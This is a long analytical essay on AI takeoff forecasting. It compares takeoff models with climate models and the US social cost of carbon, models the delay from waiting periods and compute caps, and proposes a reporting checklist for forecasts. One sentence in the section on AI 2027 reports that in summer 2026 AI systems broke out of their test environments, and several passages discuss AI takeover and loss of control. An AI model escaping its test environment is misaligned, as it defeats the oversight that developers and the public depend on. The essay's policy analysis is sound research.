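Prediction markets give people a reason to be careful, since traders lose money when they are wrong. In the simplest kind, a contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline, and people read the price as a probability. This works poorly for distant events. Suppose a trader in December 2026 believes there is a 60% chance that AI will match people at most work by the end of 2040. If the contract pays only then, and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the most it is worth paying now is

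$0.60 / 1.05^14 = $0.30

A reader who took the price as a probability would see 30% instead of 60%. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on deposits, but money may still be worth much more or much less to a trader in a world where AI does most work. The market also needs an exact rule for deciding whether the event has happened, and traders forecast whether that rule will be met, which may not be what the reader wants to know. The price also isn't independent of the models, because traders can read them.

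Extending a trend is the simplest method, so its assumptions are easy to overlook. In June 2025, titotal drew six curves through or near METR's time horizons and endorsed none of them. The table shows when each curve reaches the two levels that the *AI 2027* forecasters had chosen for a superhuman coder.

| What the curve assumes | One and a half months | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
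| Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves were too fast, at least with these thresholds. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo didn't expect an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, until November 2027. The average pace since 2019, one doubling every seven months, now looks too slow, since Kokotajlo's April estimate was four months.

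A straight-line forecast therefore still depends on which years the forecaster uses and what level the line has to reach. The trend also measures something different from what the forecaster wants to predict. METR mostly uses well-specified software tasks, so reaching a ten-year time horizon on them wouldn't show that AI could do most of the work of a nurse or a sales manager.

The AI Futures Project's models at least include explicit steps from coding to other cognitive work. In August, Kokotajlo's date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone closest to the one in question, was November 2028. That is almost two decades before the earlier of the survey's two dates, though the survey question also covered physical tasks. The model's advantage is that readers can see which steps produce the early date and reject one of them.

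### What each use demands

One of Weyant's papers, listed on C2ES's *John Weyant* page, is titled *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*. Metcalf and Stock, however, want a number. Both views can be right, because a model can be good enough for one purpose and not another.

Finding out which input matters most is the least demanding use of a model. The equations have to combine the inputs in roughly the right way, and users have to be able to change those inputs, but the forecast date can be wrong. Even Pindyck, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) reprints, recommends "a simple sensitivity analysis on key parameters" as the best that anyone can do at present. The AI Futures Model is useful in this way. METR found that changing a single parameter could move the model's date for the Automated Coder by about two decades, so researchers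 know to study that parameter.

A model is useful for comparing two policies only if it includes how each policy works and its errors affect both results about equally. Most takeoff models fail the first requirement because they contain no policies.

Estimating a date requires more evidence, because an error in the level of the forecast no longer cancels out. The model should have predicted events its authors couldn't have used to build it, and done so better than a simple trend. No takeoff model has passed this test over more than a year or two. Until one does, a takeoff model's date deserves some weight alongside surveys and trends, but a decision shouldn't depend on that date if a five-year error would be disastrous.

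Persuading people is the most demanding use of a model, because most of the audience can't check it. It also requires forecasters to be honest about how much the model contributed to their own belief. One reader of the *AI 2027* dispute pointed out that the intuition of capable forecasters, with equations chosen to fit it, is a different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation of existing trends. Both can be worth considering, but simulations can make an intuition look like an extrapolation.

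Lifland conceded that readers could come away with the wrong impression. He considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on judgement, but hesitated because he feared people outside the field would then dismiss it as useless. He added that this might be motivated reasoning. His worry is understandable, but if readers would dismiss the forecast once they knew how much of it was judgement, they are giving it weight only because they don't know. Kokotajlo did move his own median to 2028 largely because of the model. Telling readers how far the model had changed each forecaster's mind would have let them judge how much of the forecast came from the calculation.

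## How model numbers enter policy

Few officials who use a model's output have examined the model. They usually get a single figure in a document, calculated from inputs that someone else chose. The best-documented case is the social cost of carbon in the United States.

### The social cost of carbon in American rules

After the 2008 court ruling that agencies could not value emissions cuts at zero, the Obama administration asked a working group of federal agencies to agree on one value per tonne of carbon dioxide for all of them to use. The group gave equal weight to three benefit-cost IAMs, DICE, FUND and PAGE. It ran each model twice, adding a little carbon dioxide in the second run, and divided the extra damage by the extra tonnes. It repeated this thousands of times with different climate sensitivities and five scenarios for population and economic growth, then averaged the results.

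An agency multiplies the figure by the tonnes of emissions a rule would prevent and adds the result to the rule's benefits. The table gives the main official values for a tonne emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 dollars.

| Year of the figure | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 32 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2016 | 51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2017–2020 | 7 | 3% | United States only |
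| 2017–2020 | 1 | 7% | United States only |
| 2021 | 51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | 190 | 2% | Worldwide |

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions each year, with no other benefits. Its annual benefits are $1.9 billion at $190 a tonne, $510 million at $51 and $10 million at $1, so they exceed the cost only at $190, the 2023 figure.

The increase between 2010 and 2016 came mostly from newer versions of the three models. The fall in 2017 came entirely from changes in how the government used them. President Trump disbanded the working group, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept the group's three IAMs but counted only damage inside the United States, which divided the figure by about seven. Discounting at 7% instead of 3% divided it by about seven again.

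Both choices had a basis in White House guidance from 2003, which told agencies to focus on effects within the country and to report results at discount rates of 3% and 7%. Supporters of counting worldwide damage argue that each country's emissions harm the others, so if each counts only its own losses, all of them will cut emissions too little. The IAMs were also poorly suited to isolating American losses, since they mostly ignore damage abroad that reaches Americans through trade or migration. In 2020 a federal court in California rejected the domestic figure when it struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks.

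The Biden administration restored the old value of $51 a tonne in 2021, and in 2023 the EPA replaced it with a new calculation. One of the three damage estimates behind the new figure comes from a model called GIVE. At a 3% discount rate, GIVE gives $80 a tonne, almost 60% more than the old value, because of newer science and methods. Lowering the rate to 2% more than doubles the figure, to $185. The EPA had evidence for the lower rate, because returns on safe government bonds had fallen since 2003. Its three damage estimates agreed closely at 2%, but they shared the same climate model and projections of population and growth.

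In January 2025 Trump again disbanded the working group, which Biden had revived. That May the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas damage unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for most federal limits on them. Most federal analyses now leave the damage out, but the Canadian government and Minnesota's utility regulator had already adopted damage figures derived from the EPA's.

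This history partly supports Pindyck. Officials lowered the figure from $51 to $1 without changing any damage function. But critics and judges could see exactly which choices had lowered it, because the steps were public.

It is less clear that the social cost of carbon changed many decisions. The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Ritz examined major federal regulations issued from 2008 onward and found that including it rarely changed which option came out ahead. Most of those rules had other large benefits, such as lower fuel bills, and the official figure was much lower then.

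### Carbon removal that made targets reachable

Process-based IAMs affected policy through their scenarios for limiting warming to 2°C. In many of these scenarios, the world emits more than the target allows and later removes the excess from the air, mostly by growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground.

In 2015, the British climate scientist Kevin Anderson counted 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and 344 of them assumed large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, a date that had already passed.

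Discounting explains much of this. These models calculate the cheapest route, and at a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne for $200 in 50 years counts as a cost of $17 today. The model therefore selects late removal over any present cut that costs more than $17 a tonne. Johannes Emmerling and colleagues (2019) found that lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2% reduced the overshoot of a 2°C carbon budget from 46% to 16%.

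Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble" in a 2016 article. If the technology fails, people who had no part in the decision will live with the warming. Critics also argued that the scenarios made delay look acceptable, because modellers could offset each year of high emissions by assuming more removal later and still meet the target. The 1.5°C pathways that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviewed in 2018 remove between 100 billion and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century. In the early 2020s, methods other than planting and managing forests removed only about a million tonnes a year.

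Modellers reply that they answered the question they were given. Governments and researchers had mostly set targets for 2100, so models could overshoot them earlier in the century. The scenarios were also meant to show what meeting a target would require, and modellers had tested what happens without carbon capture. In its 2014 report, the panel found that ruling it out raised the cost of meeting a stringent target by a median of 138%, and that many models could not meet the target at all. Taken with that result, the scenarios show the risk of delaying emissions cuts.

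Nobody has shown that the scenarios caused governments to delay, and emissions had been rising for decades before anyone modelled removal on this scale. But the critics were right that "the target is still feasible if removal works" became "the target is still feasible". Modellers have since changed their practice somewhat. In 2019, Joeri Rogelj and colleagues proposed that scenarios fix the peak level of warming and treat removal after the peak as a separate, explicit choice.

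AI companies make a similar assumption. They expect AI to do much of the research needed to make later AI safe, which makes a fast schedule look more acceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls their plans for this "nebulous" and thinks many years of slowdown are needed even if AI helps.

### What *AI 2027* is known to have done

Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. Vance had already said so in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, a few weeks after *AI 2027* was published. He said the subject worried him. When asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

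The public record contains little more than that. It doesn't show whether Vance believed the dates, whether he looked at the models behind them or whether the scenario changed any decision. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 was about winning a race, which was not what the forecasters wanted. Axios describes the administration a year later as having only just accepted the idea of AI safety, but by then that change had many other possible causes. In the summer of 2026 alone, AI systems broke out of their test environments and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about slowing development.

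Kokotajlo told Lawfare in an interview that the scenario had spread much further than expected and that the group thought it had helped advance the discussion. That is plausible, but the claim is about public debate rather than policy, and Kokotajlo has a stake in it.

A forecast that AI will take over its own research in 2027 also doesn't imply a policy. People who accept that date may want to slow AI development because they fear losing control of it, or speed it up because they fear China. No federal rule is known to rest on the forecast, so, unlike with the social cost of carbon, there is no documented calculation to rerun when the date changes.

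### A waiting period, modelled twice

In late 2026 a takeoff model started to produce numbers about specific policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues against pausing AI development but says companies need to slow down at its most dangerous stage. He proposed legislation that would bar a significantly more capable new model from helping to improve later models for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

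The AI Futures Project published an estimate the next day. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) came out a day later and used the same group's takeoff model. The table combines results from both. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, SAR for Superhuman AI Researcher, and TED-AI for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Waiting period | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
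|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | – |

Lifland gives one figure for SAR and a range for TED-AI across the 60–90 days. The table uses one end of that range for each of the two waiting periods.

The figures look inconsistent until they are sorted by milestone. For a 60-day wait, 3.5 months to TED-AI is about 107 days, so 126 days to superintelligence, which comes later, is what one would expect. The delay grows because each new model has to wait in turn. But research continues during the wait, with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind. If the wait is w days and ends before the next model is ready, then

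time lost per new model = w · (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

A 60-day wait for a new model delays research by about five days if the model would speed up research by 10%, and by 30 days if it would double the speed.

In a simplified version of the whole process, each step takes a year of research at the pace of people working alone, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The wait is two months and is already over for the model used in the first step.

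| Step | Speed with newest model | Months without a wait | Months with a wait | Total delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4x | 3 | 4 | 1 month |
| 3 | 8x | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 months |
| 4 | 16x | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 months |

The same policy therefore causes a delay of one month or almost three, depending on the milestone.

The delay also depends on when the rule starts. In the example, a rule that began at step 3 would delay step 4 by 1.75 months instead of 2.75. Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of small improvements that never trigger it.

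*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait a set number of days before deploying a model internally. The wait starts when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. A developer could file early versions during training and use one as soon as its own wait ended. This would encourage early testing, but it could shorten the effective delay.

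Even the method of summarising the simulations can change the answer. Suppose three simulations reach a milestone after 10, 20 and 60 months without a rule, and after 14, 22 and 66 months with one. The median of the three delays is four months, but the median date moves by only two, from month 20 to month 22.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The delay can take away much of a company's lead, but it barely changes when dangerous capabilities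 arrive, because Anthropic's other research continues and the postponed model can use its findings.

Critics used these numbers against the proposals. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter if research continued during the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer is so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Gould and Bostock compare their result of 126 days, about a third of a year, with Amodei's earlier statement that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

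Limiting the computing power used to make AI more capable appears to have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use at most 15% of their computing power for this purpose, compared with 64% in their example of a company today. They roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year.

### What cancels between two runs

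A modeller can estimate a delay of two months even when the arrival date is uncertain by years, because both runs use the same inputs. Suppose each date has a standard deviation of 24 months. If the two runs drew their inputs separately, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 34 months, and a two-month delay would be invisible. With shared inputs the two dates might have a correlation of 0.999, and the standard deviation of the difference is then

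24 · √(2 × (1 − 0.999)) = 1.1 months

An error cancels only if it affects both runs equally. In the four-step example, suppose the modeller forgot six months of work that AI cannot speed up. Both dates would move by six months and the delay would stay the same.

An error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up research carries through to the estimated delay, because the waiting period works by withholding that speedup. If each model raised the speed of research by only a tenth, a 60-day wait would delay research by about five days per model instead of 30. If chips rather than AI labour limited research, the wait might cause almost no delay. The speedup estimate also looks like the weakest part of the AI Futures Model after METR's November report.

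Bodkin's variant of the model raises the same problem. In it, slower learning about real value delays TED-AI by 20 months and also changes how much each new model helps. More models would have to wait before TED-AI arrives, but each wait might delay it less. The total delay from the waits could therefore be longer or shorter, and adding 20 months to both dates would not show which.

The social cost of carbon is also a difference between two model runs. An error in the starting level of world income largely cancels out, but an error in the damage function does not, because the second run is used to measure the extra damage.

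The pacing estimates are therefore most useful for ranking policies that work in similar ways. A 60-day wait should delay AI more than a 14-day wait under almost any equations. Comparing a wait with a cap on computing power is less reliable because the estimate for a cap depends on a different part of the model, the relationship between experiments and progress. If computing power limits research more than the model assumes, a cap would cause a longer delay than estimated and a wait would cause a shorter one.

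### Forecasters who recommend policies

The AI Futures Project builds the model, forecasts with it and campaigns for a slowdown. *AI 2027* says that it is not a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy. Its successor, *AI 2040*, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast and their call for a pause in the same post.

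Forecasters who believe that an AI takeover is likely have good reason to recommend policies, just as climate economists have long recommended carbon taxes. But a forecaster who wants a pause has a motive to find early dates, small effects from weak measures and large effects from strong ones. The group's published estimates fit that pattern, with an effect of two to three days for Anthropic's training delay and a year for the cap the group proposes.

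The same pattern would appear if the forecasters were right, so it proves little. Several details count against deliberate slanting. Lifland said that the two-to-three-day figure was probably too low, called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and made an assumption about the longer wait that exaggerates its effect. Larsen and Dean called a year of delay probably insufficient, which they would be unlikely to say if they were overselling a cap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) consider caps only similar to deployment lags or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

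Gould and Bostock's calculation also gives some protection against bias, but it is limited because they used the group's model. Their result can confirm that the group ran the model correctly, but not that its equations are right. Amodei has the opposite interest because the company he runs would lose revenue in a pause. The best check would be an estimate from someone with a different model and no preferred answer.

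### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Belief in a climate model affects warming only through what people then decide to emit. AI forecasts can affect AI development much faster, because the companies and governments that read them control its pace. If a forecast gives an early date, a government may slow AI down, which makes the forecast too early, or investors and rival companies may hurry, which helps it come true.

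In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public prediction could still be correct if people reacted to it. They showed that it often can, provided the forecaster knows how people will react. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a probability p lowers it to

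0.60 − 0.4 · p

If publishing a forecast p changes the true chance to 0.60 − 0.4p, then publishing 60% makes it 36%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 43%, the solution to p = 0.60 − 0.4p.

In practice nobody knows the reaction well enough to do this. The factor of 0.4 is invented, and its sign would be the opposite if the main reaction were to race faster. The AI Futures Project forecasts the outcome without a deliberate slowdown. That condition excludes slowing down in response to the forecast, but a company that speeds up after reading it still meets the condition.

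If a pause in AI development makes it impossible to check the November forecast, nobody will know whether the forecasters averted the event or were wrong about it. Climate modellers face the same ambiguity over carbon removal, because if governments fund it on the basis of scenarios that assumed it, the modellers will seem to have predicted it.

### Choosing without one best forecast

A government can avoid some of these problems by using robust decision making, which doesn't require it to decide which forecast is right. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed this approach for long-term planning. Analysts test each policy across many plausible futures, look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, and then study the futures in which it fails.

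One simple version uses regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy would have in the same future. The next table uses invented scores that combine harm from AI with lost benefits. Lower scores are better.

| Policy | Takeoff in 2027 | Slower takeoff | Progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90 | 40 | 0 | 45 |
| 60-day wait | 80 | 24 | 2 | 35 |
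| Limit on research computing | 55 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| Long pause | 45 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

Someone certain of a takeoff in 2027 would choose the pause, and someone certain of a stall would choose no limit. A government that can't tell which future is coming has a reason to prefer the limit on research computing, which isn't the best policy in any column but is always within 12 points of the best.

The result depends on the assumed losses. If the loss from the limit in a stall were 45 points instead of 12, its largest regret would be 45 and the 60-day wait would rank higher. With this method, people have to argue about consequences instead of dates, which isn't necessarily easier. A single extreme future can also determine the result, so someone has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include. And using three models gives much less protection than it appears to if they share a feedback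 equation.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works through a numerical example in which a company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers can lose and how long any advance can be delayed.

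One policy in Gan's model moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if full-speed development is very dangerous, and from 25% to 14% if it is less dangerous. In both cases the result is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. A regulator who accepted Gan's equations could choose this policy without first deciding whether the danger was 75% or 25%.

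That shows robustness to changes in one input, but not to changes in the form of the equations. Gan also finds that committing to a policy before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside unless that research also makes AI more capable. Much safety research may do that, so the policy would need testing in models that treat the overlap between safety and capabilities research differently.

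The kind of number written into a rule also affects how much enforcement depends on models. One rule described in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would require companies to keep existential risk below, for example, 1% a month. Risk held at that limit would add up to about 11% in a year and 45% in five years. An assessor would need a model or a judgement of the risk every time the rule was applied, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Under another rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A forecast may influence the choice of nine months, but an auditor can enforce the rule by checking dates.

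Such a rule can also change as evidence arrives. The proposal by annawang starts with a wait of 10 days and could increase it to 90 as models become harder to test. A government could decide in advance to lengthen the wait if outside measurements showed AI research accelerating beyond a stated rate, and to shorten it if they didn't. It would then need to measure the acceleration correctly, but wouldn't need to predict the year it would come.

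## A standard for reporting AI takeoff forecasts

Many misunderstandings about AI forecasts start with how forecasters report them. Newspapers compared the most likely year from an old forecast with the median from a new one, and so overstated how far the forecasters had pushed back their dates. Until August 2026, readers couldn't tell whether the AI Futures Project's dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Climate economists, climate scientists and epidemiologists have had similar trouble, and each group has written rules for reporting a model's results.

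### Rules in other fields

In January 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published recommendations for calculating the social cost of carbon. The government was then averaging the results of three complete IAMs. The committee proposed replacing this with a single calculation with four modules, covering economic growth and emissions, the climate, damage, and discounting. Specialists could test or replace one module without changing the others. The committee wanted each module to be based on current science, with a documented treatment of uncertainty and enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. It also wanted the government to update the whole estimate about every five years, with public comment and outside review.

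Cai describes an error that separate modules make easier to find. Doris Folini and colleagues compared the climate equations of DICE-2016 with results from large climate models and found that Nordhaus had calibrated them badly. Nobody could have seen this from the final dollar figure, because errors in the damage function or discount rate can hide an error in the climate equations.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a different problem, since hundreds of scientists write its reports together and might use the same word for different probabilities. Under a 2010 guidance note, they report likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, with "likely" defined as at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. Confidence is rated from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. For example, a scientist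 can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have low confidence in a 90% estimate based on weak evidence.

EPIFORGE, a checklist that Simon Pollett and other epidemiologists published in 2021, has 19 items for papers that forecast epidemics. Authors should say what they are forecasting and how far ahead, and whether they made the forecast before or after the events. They should share their data and code or explain why they can't. The checklist also includes comparing the forecast with a simple benchmark, explaining the uncertainty in plain language, and giving published results a dated version number.

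In 2013, Andrea Saltelli and three colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, a more suspicious check than ordinary sensitivity analysis. Besides checking the sensitivity analysis, an auditor looks for unstated assumptions and asks whether the mathematics is there mainly to impress and whether the model answers the question that matters. The auditor also checks whether the modellers have understated or exaggerated the uncertainty to suit their argument. Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres had already examined the sensitivity analysis that Stern's team added to its climate review after criticism from Nordhaus and others. They argued in 2010 that the range of possible losses was too wide for the model to support either Stern's conclusion or Nordhaus's.

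### Whether the rules changed anything

Researchers and the EPA adopted the National Academies' modules, but the government did not keep to the schedule. Researchers built the GIVE model to follow the recommendations, and the EPA's 2023 calculation used the four modules. DICE-2023 also has a new climate module based on FAIR, a simple model the committee had used as an example. But President Trump disbanded the government's working group within three months of the committee's report, and the new official figure took almost seven years.

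There is little direct evidence on whether the EPIFORGE checklist works. Kristen Nixon and colleagues reviewed 136 American studies that forecast COVID-19 and reported in 2022 that half did not express uncertainty, 36% stated no limitations and 25% did not evaluate their own performance. Many of those studies were older than the checklist, so the figures show why epidemiologists wanted one but not whether it helped. Saltelli and colleagues found a similar problem in 2019 when they reviewed highly cited papers that included a sensitivity analysis. In 42% of the papers, the modellers had not explored the inputs properly, typically because they had changed only one at a time.

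Medicine has the longest record with reporting standards. Its CONSORT checklist for randomised trials dates from 1996, and a 2012 review combined 50 evaluations of the checklist, covering more than 16,000 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were better reported on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have better editors, so the checklist's own effect could be smaller.

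The clearest success came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which could reject forecasts. From 2020 it collected forecasts from dozens of American teams, accepting only dated files in a fixed format. Each forecast of deaths had to include 23 points on its probability distribution, so every team that took part reported its uncertainty. AI forecasters mostly publish on their own websites, where no editor can reject a forecast, so a standard for them depends on readers and funders asking for it.

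### Eleven things to report

The following checklist adapts these rules to AI forecasts. It assumes a forecast from an explicit model.

1. Define the milestone and the conditions. Mowshowitz lists six different things that people mean by an AI timeline, from the first AI with some ability to the death of everyone, and their dates could be years apart. The AI Futures Project's definition of an Automated Coder passes because it describes a choice that a company would make. Bill Gates's advice to prepare for 20 years of "tumultuous" AI disruption fails. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an archive of such statements, counts it as a forecast, but nobody will be able to say in 2046 whether it came true.

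2. Label every input as measured, estimated or guessed, so that readers know where better data would help. METR passed when it called the values in its small model educated guesses. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR (2026) found in a review that the results said little about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A label of "measured" on that survey would have been a failure.

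3. Give results under at least two equation shapes, because drawing inputs at random can't reveal a wrong equation. Whitfill and Wu pass, because they reported both versions of their equation for research output although only one supports a runaway. The RE-Bench forecast of 2025 fails, since the forecasters tried several ceilings for one S-shaped curve and no other curve.

4. Give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the probability of arrival before any date that matters for a decision. Halstead's 60% for January 2030 and 80% for January 2035 meet the second half of this item. The title of Gould and Bostock's post says that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by "only 126 days". The text rounds this to about four months, but someone who sees only the title gets a figure to the nearest day and no range.

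5. List what the model omits, with the direction in which each omission probably moves the result. In August, Halstead wrote that the model's projections of computing power dated from December and that he now expected more investment, which points to an earlier date. That passes. GATE's technical paper failed for at least one expert reader, Ryan Greenblatt, who couldn't tell whether some factors were in the model or not. Forecasters should also be careful about adding omissions together. In a version of DICE that Cai describes, uncertain long-run growth raises the social cost of carbon and so does the risk of a climate tipping point, but the two together raise it no further than one alone.

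6. Keep the model's output separate from the final view. The AI Futures Project does this in its posts, but some journalists mistook Lifland's date on its website for Kokotajlo's. According to Longterm Wiki, the project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default to reduce the confusion. A name beside each date would fix it more reliably.

7. Publish the code and a dated archive of forecasts. Small choices in code can have large effects. Early versions of DICE moved forward in ten-year steps, and Cai reports that this raised the best carbon tax by up to roughly half compared with a yearly version. The AI Futures Project passes on the archive, since Kokotajlo's August forecast has its own dated page. Forecasts in interviews usually fail unless someone else saves them, as AI Forecast Ledger did when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put human-level AI two to three years away.

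8. Split each change into new evidence and remodelling. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that its model's date had moved about three to five years later and said how much each cause had contributed, which passes. The list of reasons in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts newly tested AI models beside Kokotajlo's changed opinion about the required time horizon, with no number of months against either.

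9. Flag confidential and unpublished inputs, and say how much depends on them. METR included a table of the important evidence about Anthropic that it could and couldn't discuss. The AI Futures Project also passed in August, when Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations a year and named the unpublished test, by P-Zero Research, that had persuaded him. Kokotajlo's remark in December about private information pointing to earlier dates fails, because it gave readers neither the source nor the size of the effect.

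10. State the forecasters' policy positions and financial interests. These don't show that a forecast is wrong, but they tell a reader which choices to check first. Lifland wrote in December that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and put this ahead of his estimates of what each of Anthropic's measures would achieve. A group that campaigned for a pause and published the same estimates without saying so would fail.

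11. Publish outside reviews, including the hostile ones. More than 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027* before it came out, but readers had no reviews to consult, and the bug in the timeline model survived until titotal ran the model backwards. Epoch AI did better with GATE.

### Two reviews of GATE

Epoch AI sent reviewers a short form asking for the paper's strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements, and put the answers online. The economist Ben Golub, whose review appears in full, calls GATE "an impressive achievement" and would recommend it to an economics journal. He particularly likes that, in the model, better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only the chips a company buys next.

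His main criticism is about how GATE models AI and people working together. GATE uses one constant, ρ, to set how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another, and therefore how much the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Golub doubts that human and AI work will keep fitting together in the same way. An AI that does routine work today makes an experienced colleague more valuable, but a later one might supervise that colleague or take the job. He suspects that many of GATE's general predictions would not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy. This objection matters more than a complaint about a single number would, because Epoch AI tells users to trust GATE's general predictions more than its exact figures.

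In the earlier formula for research output, which has the same form, a hundredfold increase in labour doubles output when σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 30 when σ is 2. If σ rose from 0.5 to 2 while labour was growing, output would rise slowly towards its ceiling and then grow rapidly. No constant value of σ produces that path, so a user who tried every value would never see it.

Golub also questions GATE's benevolent planner. The companies that decide how much to spend on AI research don't receive all of its benefits or bear all of its risks, such as loss of control over weapons. He suggests adding taxes and subsidies to the model, which he thinks would be easy. GATE could then compare policies, which most takeoff models can't do. He also isn't sure that the usual assumption in economics, that companies do too little research, holds for AI, so a slowdown might be good for society.

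Greenblatt's comments, also on Epoch AI's site, are harsher. He spent about three hours on them and skimmed parts of the paper. He couldn't see how GATE handles what he considers the most important questions about takeoff: how the returns to software research fall as software approaches its limits, how much better AI gets at research as companies train it with more computation, and whether AI could speed up chip factory construction. As far as he could tell, GATE makes "fatal assumptions" about these questions that amount to ignoring superhuman performance.

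When Greenblatt ran GATE online, its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median. He suspected that no available settings would reproduce his view. If he was right, GATE's range doesn't describe the disagreement among experts, and an official who treated the 95th percentile as a cautious worst case would be planning for a milder scenario than Greenblatt's median.

Golub's review would leave a reader thinking that GATE needs a few extensions, while Greenblatt's might persuade them to start again from Davidson's model. Because the reviews differ so much, the points they agree on deserve more weight than usual. Both reviewers found the treatment of inference, the computation used to run a trained AI, hard to follow. Golub couldn't see why a larger model would need proportionally less computation for a task when the largest models usually cost the most to run, and Greenblatt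 asked whether including inference made any difference to the results. Both also wanted the paper itself to show some example forecasts.

Reviewers of confidential material should also be allowed to say whether the company removed anything and whether a finding depended on it. METR had that permission, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check who is right, but they know the disagreement exists and that Anthropic couldn't have suppressed it.

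### The November update, item by item

The AI Futures Project published its November 2026 update five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The update is a hard test for a reporting standard because the forecasters were in a hurry.

| Item | Met? | What the update does |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone and conditions | Mostly | Defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI, and assumes no "substantial deliberate slowdown". What counts as substantial is open to argument. |
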